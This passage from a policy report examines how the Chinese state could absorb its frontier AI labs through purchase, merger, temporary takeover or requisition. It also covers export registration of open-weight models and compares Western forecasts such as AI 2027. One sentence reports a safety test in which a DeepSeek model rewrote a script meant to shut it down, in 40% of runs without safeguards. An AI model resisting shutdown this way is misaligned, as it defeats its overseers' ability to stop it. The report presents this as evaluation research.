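| Merger or joint company | Six months to over a year | Owners get shares in the new company, or cash | Slow, and needs a large majority of votes |
| Temporary takeover by a regulator | Days, once a law allows it | Nobody at first; owners keep their shares | No such law for AI labs yet |
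| Transfer of staff and chips to a state body | Weeks for staff, months for chips | The lab, for its chips; shareholders get little | Researchers may not come |
| Requisition under mobilisation law | Days | The lab, for direct losses | Covers equipment, not companies |

### Buying or merging the labs

The state would need no special powers to buy shares in a lab. Under the Company Law, a shareholder in a limited company who wants to sell to an outsider must normally give the other shareholders 30 days to match the offer. The national AI fund is a direct shareholder in DeepSeek, so its 0.39% stake would let it match an outsider's bid for Liang Wenfeng's shares. This right could be more useful to the state than the fund's tiny vote. But it applies only if Liang wants to sell, the company's articles can override it, and it would normally end once DeepSeek became a joint-stock company to list.

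Buying control of the labs would be expensive. In June 2026, according to Jiang, DeepSeek was worth about $59 billion, Moonshot $30 billion, MiniMax $18 billion and Zhipu (Z.ai) $95 billion. A 51% stake in all four would have cost about $103 billion in total, and DeepSeek's value has since risen by half. State buyers also have to follow rules on valuing what they buy, though these may change because the National People's Congress (2026) was revising the law on state-owned company assets in April.

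In a merger, the labs could dissolve into a new company or an existing state one. The Company Law requires approval by two-thirds of the votes at each limited company, and creditors can demand repayment or a guarantee. The competition regulator may take up to 180 days to review a large merger, though it would hardly delay a merger the Politburo wanted. A shareholder who votes against the merger can ask the company to buy its shares at a reasonable price. That right would not help Tencent or China Mobile at DeepSeek, because they invested through partnerships and Liang's consulting company casts the partnerships' votes.

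A joint company would be gentler. China Mobile, for example, could own 51%, while the labs contributed engineers, chips and models in return for the other 49%. The labs would survive, but each would have good reason to hold back its best people from the joint company.

### Taking charge without buying

China's Commercial Bank Law and Insurance Law already let regulators put their own teams in charge of failing banks and insurers for up to two years. The insurance regulator did this to the private insurer Anbang in February 2018. When it gave up control two years later, a state-run industry fund owned about 98% of Anbang's successor.

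These laws protect depositors and policyholders, and AI has no equivalent. The CAC can suspend a lab's service, but no AI rule lets it replace the lab's managers. In an emergency, the legislature could pass such a law within weeks. It would suit an unsafe lab best, since officials could take charge first and decide later whether to buy the lab. But publishing it would immediately worry every other founder.

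Beijing could instead move a lab's staff and chips to a state body without acquiring the company. Under the Labour Contract Law, employees can resign with 30 days' notice, and a lab under pressure could waive its non-compete agreements. The state body would buy or lease the chips. Shareholders would be left with a company that held an office lease, a brand and the code. The state body could license the code, or partly do without it if the lab had published its latest model.

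This route avoids a fight over shares, but a lab can't lawfully transfer its engineers to another employer without their consent. A transfer would also be the worst outcome for investors, who would be left with a company worth very little and probably no claim to compensation for the departed staff.

### Requisition

The revised National Defence Mobilisation Law took effect on 1 October 2026. Under the official text in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), the legislature's standing committee can order full or partial mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests are under threat. If the threat is direct and urgent, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act immediately and report to the committee at the same time. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026) argues that in practice the revision strengthens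 the party's and Xi's direct control and leaves state bodies out of the decision.

Analysts disagree about whether the new law is easier to invoke. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) suggests that the law's reference to a "direct threat" may allow Beijing to use it short of war. But the 2010 version also had a direct-threat clause, and *China’s National Defense Mobilization System* (Thorne, 2024) had already described a system built for both war and other emergencies. The revision did add "development interests", which in principle could cover a foreign embargo on chips. State media, including Global Times in *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), reject the idea that the revision lowers the threshold for war.

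The law is better suited to taking a data centre than a company. Under the April 2026 draft, officials could requisition "civil resources", meaning facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that people or organisations own or use. That would include chips a lab rents from a Chinese cloud provider, but it would not naturally include shares, and it is doubtful whether it would include a model's weights. County governments would register what they took, issue a receipt and return the property after use. They would also pay for direct losses, which probably would not include the value of a lost lead over a rival lab.

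The final law is tougher because its chapter on requisition now also covers expropriation, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Expropriation lets the state take property permanently rather than borrow it, as it does under requisition. The chapter's title includes both terms, although the Institute for the Study of War writes that expropriation replaces requisition. Expropriation wasn't new to defence law, since China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already provided for "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct losses from both.

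The April draft covers people separately. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 could be required to support military operations, and specialists could be required to serve beyond those ages. Their employers would keep paying their wages. A company that refused a requisition would get a deadline to comply. If it missed the deadline, it would be forced to comply and might be fined.

Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* counts even a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilise, which is a fair description of wartime. But in peacetime, the duty to hold drills and keep reserves of data and software falls on organisations with military research, production or repair tasks, and the frontier labs have very few known tasks of this kind. The list of sectors that must provide defence services in Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National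 Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) includes telecoms and cybersecurity but not AI by name.

The labs could be affected more by a peacetime duty in the law, which requires organisations to answer surveys of the country's mobilisation potential truthfully and completely. Beijing could use a survey of chips to learn how much compute each lab has, without sending inspectors or owning shares.

Legal power doesn't guarantee useful results. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites an estimate by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs, even though China has about 70% of the world's production capacity. The main reason was that civilian firms are hard to mobilise. County officials who have trouble requisitioning drones would probably have more trouble taking over a computing cluster that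 only a few dozen engineers know how to run.

### Awkward companies to take over

A state body would find it very hard to outvote Liang for control of DeepSeek, but could take control very easily with his help. If he handed over the votes of the two investor partnerships and of Ningbo Cheng'en, which he probably also directs, the state body would have 74% of the votes, enough to approve a merger, without buying out any outside investors.

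In August, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had a large enough stake to block a merger but not to approve one. If votes were proportional to economic stakes, he and the eighteen government bodies behind Moonshot together had 69.9% of the vote, enough to approve one.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, can't sell his control of the company. He had 72.1% of the votes at listing because his shares carry extra votes, which end under Hong Kong's listing rules when he transfers the shares or leaves the board. A state fund that bought him out would get roughly a fifth of the company, but not his voting majority. Beijing could end that majority without buying anything by getting him to resign as a director.

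Z.ai is the most exposed of the four to a buyer its founders don't want, since its founding group held only 30.2% at listing. But under Hong Kong's takeover code, such a buyer would have to budget for more than 51%. DeepSeek would come under a similar rule if it listed in Shanghai.

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax would be harder to absorb because their parent companies are in the Cayman Islands, where a Chinese order has no direct force. Beijing could seize the Chinese subsidiaries and leave foreign shareholders with a parent company that no longer owns the Chinese business. China's Foreign Investment Law entitles them to fair compensation if the state expropriates their investment, and they would surely sue abroad if Beijing didn't pay. Moonshot removed this obstacle when it dismantled its overseas holding company for its listing, so it is now easier to absorb than it was in 2025.

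Qwen, Hunyuan and Doubao have no shares of their own that would give a buyer control, so the state would have to buy their huge parent companies or split off the AI teams. Even a majority of Alibaba's shares might not give the state control, because a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the company's directors, and changing that right takes 95% of the votes cast. A split would also be difficult because the teams share chips, data and engineers with the parents' cloud, shopping and messaging businesses. A separate Qwen company would probably have to rent its computers back from Alibaba. Requisition or a joint company would suit these labs better than a purchase.

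### Five conditions

The Cairo Review names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. It doesn't connect them to legal routes, so the matches below are inferences from what each route can achieve.

| Condition | Most likely route |
|---|---|
| An indispensable lab resists state guidance | Sale or transfer of the founder's votes, under pressure |
| A grave safety or political incident | Temporary takeover, under a new law |
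| War or an acute crisis | Requisition |
| American labs leap ahead while Chinese firms' incentives diverge from the state's | Merger or joint company |
| Loss of control over compute | Transfer of chips and staff to a state body |

Beijing would be in its greatest hurry if the United States leapt ahead in AI, but a merger is one of the slowest ways to take over the labs. Officials might therefore move people and chips first and leave the companies' legal status for later.

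The compute condition covers labs that depend on offshore clusters, foreign clouds or foreign capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable. Owning such a lab would not move any chips it rents in Malaysia to China. The state would have to offer replacements, and if those were in a state data centre, it would control the lab's compute regardless of who owned the lab.

### A founder who refuses

Suppose a private lab with DeepSeek's share structure builds a system that is a year ahead of any other in China at doing AI research. The security services ask for the unreleased model so they can look for flaws in foreign networks. The founder refuses because he thinks the model is unsafe for that use and fears that the lab would lose its remaining foreign chips to sanctions.

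If meetings and the usual pressure over stock listings and travel failed, officials could issue a formal order under the intelligence law. If the lab's head still refused, police could enter the lab and copy the model. But the state would want the next version too, so it would need the engineers to keep working.

The obvious compromise is for the founder to keep his economic interest and give up his votes, much as Jack Ma did at Ant. With this share structure, he could do so quickly by signing over the consulting company and his main partnership. The state would have absorbed the lab if a state body received the votes, since it would then hold more than half, but the lab would remain private if they went to a respected engineer whom officials trusted. Beijing would have good reason to prefer the engineer, because he would be more likely to keep the staff, and foreign customers and governments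 would find it harder to call the lab a state company.

If the founder refused this too, prosecutors could look for a crime. A conviction for certain economic offences bars a person from serving as a company director for five years, but it doesn't take away his shares. A court could sell them to pay a fine or compensate victims, after giving the other shareholders 20 days to match the price. By then the state would probably have been running the lab for a year or more through managers it had approved.

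The lab is a year ahead because of its staff, so replacing them would put that lead at risk. Some in the security services might still want majority ownership, because it would let the state replace them all, while half-measures would leave the lab full of the founder's friends. The most sensible form of absorption would be an early and generous purchase that honoured the staff's share options. However, this would also reward the founder for refusing, which might encourage other founders to do the same.

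### A war over Taiwan

An official linked the mobilisation law to Xi's "historic mission of national unification", according to Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for 'national unification'* (2026). OSW sees the law as long-term preparation for a possible conflict with the United States and finds no sign that Beijing plans to attack soon. If war broke out, it would affect the labs within hours.

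Chinese firms would lose the chips they rent abroad, new shipments from Nvidia, and the foreign memory that Huawei needs. They would have to rely on the chips already in China, with few replacements for any that failed.

Beijing could order mobilisation the same day. Military units would submit their needs, and local governments would requisition data centres to meet them. The April draft allowed requisition only where reserves couldn't meet the need in time. That condition would be easy to satisfy unless the state had quietly stockpiled AI chips. Officials could also take control of information networks and assign engineers to defence work.

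Early in a war, the armed forces would mostly want to run existing models to translate intercepted messages, plan supplies and search for software flaws. Training a new frontier model takes months and might not finish before the war ended. The state would therefore have reason to move chips away from training, which would delay AGI. A short war would give Beijing almost no reason to merge the labs.

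In a long war, by contrast, a shrinking stock of chips might make it impossible to do several large training runs at once, and the leadership would then have to choose one. It could give the best lab the chips and send it engineers from the others. The mobilisation law already lets ministries arrange for organisations to lend technology and staff to those doing military research, so the war effort would not require a change in the labs' ownership.

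The labs might then run out of money. They would have lost their foreign customers and much of their compute, while still paying engineers working for the army. Beijing could subsidize them or bail them out in exchange for shares, probably at a fraction of their prewar price.

The end of a war would give the state another reason to buy the labs. Under the law, the government must lift mobilisation measures once the threat has passed, and requisitioned equipment would go back to its owners. If the leadership wanted to keep directing the labs, it would need a legal basis that didn't end with the war, and a majority of the shares would provide one.

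## What consolidation would mean for open-weight models

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all publish the weights of their main models. Absorption by the state would probably end the open release of China's strongest models, because a secret national project could hardly publish its best work. But labs can also stop releasing weights for their own reasons, and Beijing can block a release without owning the lab.

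### Why the labs publish

Open-weight models are usually less open than the term "open-source" suggests. *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), a policy brief on the commerce ministry's website, explains that the standard the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024 requires developers to provide the complete code, the parameters and clear information about the training data. Chinese labs generally publish the parameters and a technical paper but not the data, so outsiders can run and modify a model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

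Publishing model weights suits labs that are short of chips, because users supply their own computing power. A lab with a closed model needs computing power for every question a customer asks. Foreign users of an open model can also keep their data off Chinese servers.

DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* begins in late 2022, when the American chip controls and ChatGPT arrived within weeks of each other. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China. 武 (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考*, describes DeepSeek's answer as using software to make up for hardware (以软补硬), spreading the result through open source, and building an ecosystem first. If foreign developers write their tools for a Chinese model, its successor will fit those tools too. Enough of this would make Chinese designs a de facto standard.

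Openness also helps labs hire, since researchers like others to see and use their work. DeepSeek presents its open approach as a matter of principle. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, it describes itself as a research team that is exploring AGI and wants to make the technology widely available.

The state has gained a good deal from open-weight models. Its plan to spread AI through the economy needs cheap models that any factory or ministry can install, and in April 2025 a brief on the commerce ministry's website urged officials to make the most of the trend. The armed forces can download the models too. Abroad, Chinese models have won users whom a state company could not easily have reached. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt and Nong (2025), finds that government support contributed substantially to this success but warns that it may not continue. Meinhardt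 and Nong are also unsure whether the labs can build a lasting business on models they give away.

### Why release cannot be undone

The case against releasing open weights gets stronger as the models improve, because neither a new law nor a new owner can take a model back once thousands of people have the files. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and resell its work.

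A lab that releases a model's weights also loses most of its control over how people use the model. When DeepSeek runs a model on its own servers, it can filter dangerous requests and block abusive users, but those filters don't come with the weights. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In an earlier *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's own researchers found that open models were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

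Wrongly allowing the release of an open-weight model is a much worse mistake than wrongly delaying it. A lab whose harmless model is held back for three months loses some customers but can publish later, whereas officials cannot undo the release of a model that turns out to be good at attacking power grids. An official who expects each model to be more dangerous than the last therefore has good reason to wait.

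A secret national project would have even more to lose from publishing its models. Foreign competitors could start from a published model, just as Shanghai AI Laboratory started from one of Z.ai's. The project would have to hide its intermediate models and methods as well as the final result. Publication also gives away some of the knowledge that travel limits on researchers are meant to keep in China.

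Open weights can be defended on safety grounds too, because outsiders can find faults in a model they can inspect, and defenders as well as attackers can use it. This argument is strongest when many people have similar models. It is much weaker for a model far ahead of all others, because an attacker may need only a few days with it to do damage, before defenders have fixed anything.

### From a roundtable to a register

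Chinese legal experts proposed a compromise at a roundtable in May 2026. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while more advanced technology would have to pass a security review. Developers could release the most sensitive frontier models only inside China, or not at all. A journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary, which Reuters described in a story in The Straits Times. The experts had no power to make rules, but publication in an official journal suggests their idea was at least respectable.

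Over the next two months the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Officials from the planning agency also attended. According to Reuters' sources, the talks covered both closed and more open models, though any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of a company's AI technology as an offence under the national security law.

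The rules proposed in October were milder than these talks had suggested. On 16 October the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have come out by early December.

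The draft treats models differently depending on how they reach foreign users. The table combines the announcement with the commerce ministry spokesperson's answers from the same day.

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Model or method already public | Outside the controls |
| Online access through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
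| Light version that runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | Licence, issued automatically |
| Restricted model on the lab's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence |
| Prohibited technology, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code | No export |

According to 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model is restricted if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all pass 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but also qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. The published weights of V4-Pro, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and has no such exemption.

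The ranking test probably matters most, because a lab could avoid it only by building a worse model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or piece of text. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens would therefore need about 330 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations. Many large models activate far fewer because they use only a small part of their network for each token. A lab could also stay below 2 trillion parameters by building a slightly smaller model.

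The exemption for public technology protects models that are already published, but a new frontier model isn't public until the lab publishes it, so its release would need a licence under the draft. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that future open releases would get licences automatically, and the ministry's spokesperson said approval should come more or less on filing. Even with automatic approval, the requirement would give the state a new way to control releases, because officials could make licences for a particular kind of model subject to review. Beijing used the same catalogue this way in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, which gave China a say over any deal.

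Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The last requirement would have applied to Meta's purchase of Manus. Companies have to judge for themselves whether the rules cover them. They must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, which is an awkward fit for a model that anyone may download.

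DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said both companies had completed the procedure for open release and overseas licensing. The account argued that the ministry's list sets boundaries and does not simply restrict exports, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax confirmed its registration in a Hong Kong stock-exchange filing the next day. The filing covers several recent models and some then-unreleased ones, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

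AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), a Reuters story, called this state approval. That is a little strong for a registration, and foreigners had been using both companies' models for years. Some in the industry welcomed the clarity. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), one start-up founder said that smaller firms had been guessing what was legal and so had held back abroad.

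Registration is a form of general regulation, the mildest of the five steps of control. But because MiniMax registered models before releasing them, the ministry now learns about some of them earlier than it otherwise might. It learns little about what they can do, since the form doesn't appear to require test results. Labs also don't have to register models they keep in-house.

### The labs' own limits

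Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the draft. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which erased about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model's 33%. The published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and someone with the right data could probably restore some of the ability Moonshot removed.

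Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, twelve days after launching the model. By 3 December, the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The October draft had evidently not stopped a private lab from publishing the weights of a model that good.

DeepSeek set out stricter conditions for open release on 3 December in its *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. It says it will keep publishing weights, but it now approves online service and open release separately. The fullest account, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), reports that before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters it uses on its own servers. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

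In each of these areas, DeepSeek compares the new model with what other developers already offer:

- L1: the model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it once it passes the ordinary safety tests.
- L2: it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the best models that companies offer only as a service. DeepSeek must also analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, and an ethics committee must approve the release.
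- L3: it matches or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek may publish it only if a documented safety margin remains between the remaining risk and the red line.

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product. It can invite outside experts, but none of the press accounts mentions a seat for the government. As 刘 points out, nobody knows yet whether companies will keep such promises when they cost money.

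Because the levels are relative, an ability can be L3 one year and L1 the next, after other developers have caught up. DeepSeek is in effect asking how much danger its own release would add. But a system that deserved to be called AGI would almost certainly be L3 when it first appeared, so DeepSeek might keep its most important model closed without any order from Beijing.

### Three futures for a frontier model

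If a Chinese lab finishes a model as good as the best American one, what happens next depends on who controls its release. The delays in the table run from the model's launch or, for a state project, from its completion. Those in the first row reflect recent practice, and the others are rough guesses.

| Who decides | What comes out | Delay | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab under registration | Full weights, or a version without some dangerous abilities | Two weeks to a few months | Anyone |
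| Private lab with a state veto | A smaller or older model; online access to the best one | Three to twelve months | Anyone for the weaker models, approved Chinese users for the best |
| State project | Perhaps small or outdated versions | A year or more, or never | Ministries, the armed forces, selected companies and friendly governments |

Under registration, the lab would probably launch an online service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited twelve days after launching K3.1 Pro to publish its weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, but its weights became public only in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The wait lets a lab earn some money and find faults before others can download the model. If its tests found something alarming, the lab might withhold the weights altogether or, as MiniMax did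 with M4, offer certain abilities only to selected Chinese institutions.

A state veto over releases would give Beijing control of them while leaving the lab with its owners. The reviewing officials would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a popular model, so they would probably be slow to approve releases. They might wait until a foreign developer had published something similar, since keeping the model secret would then matter much less. The lab could still sell online access abroad if it had enough chips.

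Officials might also try the roundtable's idea of releasing weights only inside China. This would let Chinese companies keep learning from one another, but it would be hard to enforce. If 200 organisations held copies and each had a 1% chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A domestic release would therefore work only if it were limited to a small group of users, which would exclude most Chinese developers.

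A state project would be secret by default, because of its purpose more than its ownership, since state laboratories publish models too, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's trillion-parameter one. A state owner might keep publishing if it mainly wanted prestige or wide adoption, but it would not if it believed it was building a decisive strategic advantage. A government with that belief is also the most likely to absorb the labs.

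### Foreign users and Chinese influence

After a takeover, foreign users could keep running their existing copies of Kimi and DeepSeek, and other developers could keep improving them, but users would lose access to the next models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If Chinese releases stopped and nobody replaced them, that gap would grow to 16 to 19 months within a year, assuming closed models kept improving at the same pace.

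If Chinese labs stopped releasing open-weight models, most companies that can afford American services would switch to those. Universities, small firms and governments that want to run AI on their own machines would find the Chinese models harder to replace, unless American or European developers published open models that were as good. American politicians already want such an alternative, and its developers would gain a large market.

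Beijing's influence would fall more slowly than downloads of Chinese models, because companies take time to replace working software. It could also try to offer access as a favour. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July, according to Ma. A state project could offer those governments a strong model on Chinese-run servers. Because Beijing could switch the service off, this might give it more power over each government than a free download does, but the governments would also be less keen to depend on it.

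These losses give Beijing a real reason not to absorb the labs, but they probably wouldn't stop it. If China's leaders expected AGI to determine the balance of power, they would give up a lot of goodwill among foreign programmers to keep it secret. They wouldn't do so if they saw AI mainly as an industry, but then they would also have little reason to seize the labs.

### What a closed model would prove

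A lab may stop publishing its best models for commercial or safety reasons, although if DeepSeek did so, many people abroad would conclude that the state had taken over. It may want to charge for a model that competitors would otherwise host for less, and the investors who have just put $16 billion into DeepSeek will eventually expect some revenue. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed even though it is not a state company. DeepSeek has now said when it would withhold a model for safety reasons.

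A lab closing its best model is only weak evidence that the state has secretly taken over the lab. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially puts the chance of a secret takeover at 10%, and that the lab would close the model 90% of the time after a takeover and 60% of the time without one. Seeing the model closed should raise the observer's estimate only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%.

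If China's labs stopped publishing open-weight models, observers could learn more from how they did it than from the fact that they stopped. A lab acting for profit would keep selling online access and might still publish smaller models, while one acting for safety would probably describe the tests that worried it. If Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all stopped publishing models of any size within a few weeks and gave no reason, the obvious explanation would be a government order. But that could easily be an order from MOFCOM to stop issuing automatic licences, which MOFCOM can give without owning shares in the labs.

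## How Western analysts' forecasts differ

Western analysts study the same companies and many of the same documents, but their forecasts range from a merger of China's leading labs within about two years to no national AGI project. They disagree partly about what Beijing will do and partly about how to describe it.

### AI 2027 and the merged labs

The best-known forecast of consolidation is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a story that follows the arrival of superhuman AI month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In the story, an invented company called DeepCent stands in for China's best lab, and another called OpenBrain for America's.

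In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional Chinese lab DeepCent is about six months behind its fictional American rival OpenBrain in mid-2026, mainly because it has too few chips. China's leader distrusts software companies and would rather build factories, but hawks in the party convince him that he can't ignore AGI any longer, and he begins "the nationalization of Chinese AI research". At first the labs only exchange ideas. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide jobs among their data centres, and by mid-2027 the best researchers have joined a collective led by DeepCent. A guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant has a huge data centre and secure housing for them.

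In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI labs mainly because it is short of compute. A country with fewer chips has more to gain from pooling them, which may be why the American president in the scenario leaves OpenBrain in private hands. His advisers warn that nationalising it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Nobody in the chapter on China raises that worry about DeepCent, although it depends on its researchers just as much.

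In *AI 2027*, the merged lab's mix of chips makes training slow and prone to failure, as it probably would in reality. But in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, and the lab uses it to fix most of these problems within about a month. Without the theft, pooling resources would have helped DeepCent much less, at least at first.

| Element | In the scenario | By early December 2026 |
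|---|---|---|
| China's share of world AI compute | About 12% in mid-2026 | 9% to 13%, depending on whether chips rented abroad count |
| Chips in China | 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 | About 1.8 million in April, plus 1 million rented abroad |
| Gap behind the best American models | About six months | About four months on one index in August |
| Sharing between labs | Ideas from mid-2026, weights and tasks by December | No reported order to share; several labs publish weights by choice |
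| Compute working for one group | Almost half of China's | Rival companies each have their own |
| New AI chips | Over 80% go to one site, rising above 90% by December | Many customers compete for them |
| Size of the main site | 2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027 | About 81,000 at Huawei's Horinger site |
| Researchers | Merge into one collective by mid-2027 | Work for rival labs; some need approval to travel |

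The scenario predicted compute and the gap between models fairly well, but it predicted the Chinese government's response to them poorly. It probably overestimated the number of chips in China, though the real count is very uncertain. Horinger, which belongs to a chipmaker, has about 4% of the capacity that the scenario predicted Tianwan would have two months from now.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that the events of "China Wakes Up", the mid-2026 chapter of their scenario *AI 2027*, had not yet happened. They said they weren't China experts but would probably have heard if the party had merged the country's AI projects. They were also unsure about the four-month gap between US and Chinese models, because it implied that China should already have a model as good as Mythos Preview, and they didn't think it did.

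Slower AI progress could explain the delay. In August they estimated that real progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. If the Chinese leadership reacts to what AI can do, its reaction should also come later. The scenario reaches July 2026 about 15 months after its publication. At 90% of that speed, the same point would come after 16.7 months, in late August 2026. At 70%, it would come after 21.4 months, in mid-January 2027, so slower progress can explain the delay for only a few more weeks.

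It became weaker still in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring superhuman AI researchers, which a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human team without AI. The technology may therefore be ahead of the scenario, while the Chinese merger hasn't begun.

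Their dates have moved in both directions before. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added that November. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Two months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the group presents this as a recommendation, not a new forecast of what Beijing will do.

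It would be unfair to hold the AI Futures Project to every detail of *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that working out a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. Some of the scenario's figures also don't fit together very well. In February 2027 the guarded zone has 40% of China's compute, which is about 5% of the world's if China still has 12%, but the project gives 10% in its short summary.

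Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and the merger of China's labs is a large part of their scenario. An error about a detail such as the nuclear power plant would matter little. But their forecast for China would be plainly wrong if AI were doing most AI research by the end of 2027 and China's labs still had separate staff, chips and managers.

### Growing obligations, or steering

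Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in June 2025, expected private labs to take on public duties, such as sharing data, while remaining privately owned. He called this arrangement "unambiguous state integration" and thought the party was building an approach it could reuse in other fields. The arrangement would also undermine American export controls, which depend on distinguishing civilian from military users.

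Johnson's forecast gives little reason to expect Beijing to absorb the labs, though his language is alarming. If the whole system ties firms to the party's goals, the state gains less from owning any one of them.

The evidence since then is mixed. Some of the labs' staff need permission to travel, and labs must register technology before licensing it abroad. But state investors put money into DeepSeek in October 2026 on its founder's terms. If state money brings public duties, that was the time to impose them. Nobody has reported any, though they could be in a private agreement.

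Johnson's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he gives no date or threshold. It would be seriously weakened if DeepSeek worked on large state projects for several years and still kept its data, methods and research plans to itself.

A June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review agrees that the state would gain influence, but gives more weight to the limits on that influence. Beijing can make a lab cooperate much more easily than it can make the lab good at research. The essay therefore expects the state to build a "strategic exoskeleton" around the labs, with compute from central state companies, government purchasing, common standards and model evaluations, and to formally seize them only as a last resort.

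The Cairo Review argues that China is further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to functional control. In its view, the danger in China is that state control gradually becomes too burdensome for the companies, while the danger in the United States is that labs keep too much freedom until a crisis, when the government intervenes in a hurry.

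Whether China or the United States has tighter control depends on what the state is trying to control. China is well ahead in restricting researchers' travel and in requiring companies to file chatbots with regulators before launch. But the United States had gone further in restricting foreign access to the best models. In June, Washington barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, while Beijing's October draft would leave online access alone and license new open releases automatically.

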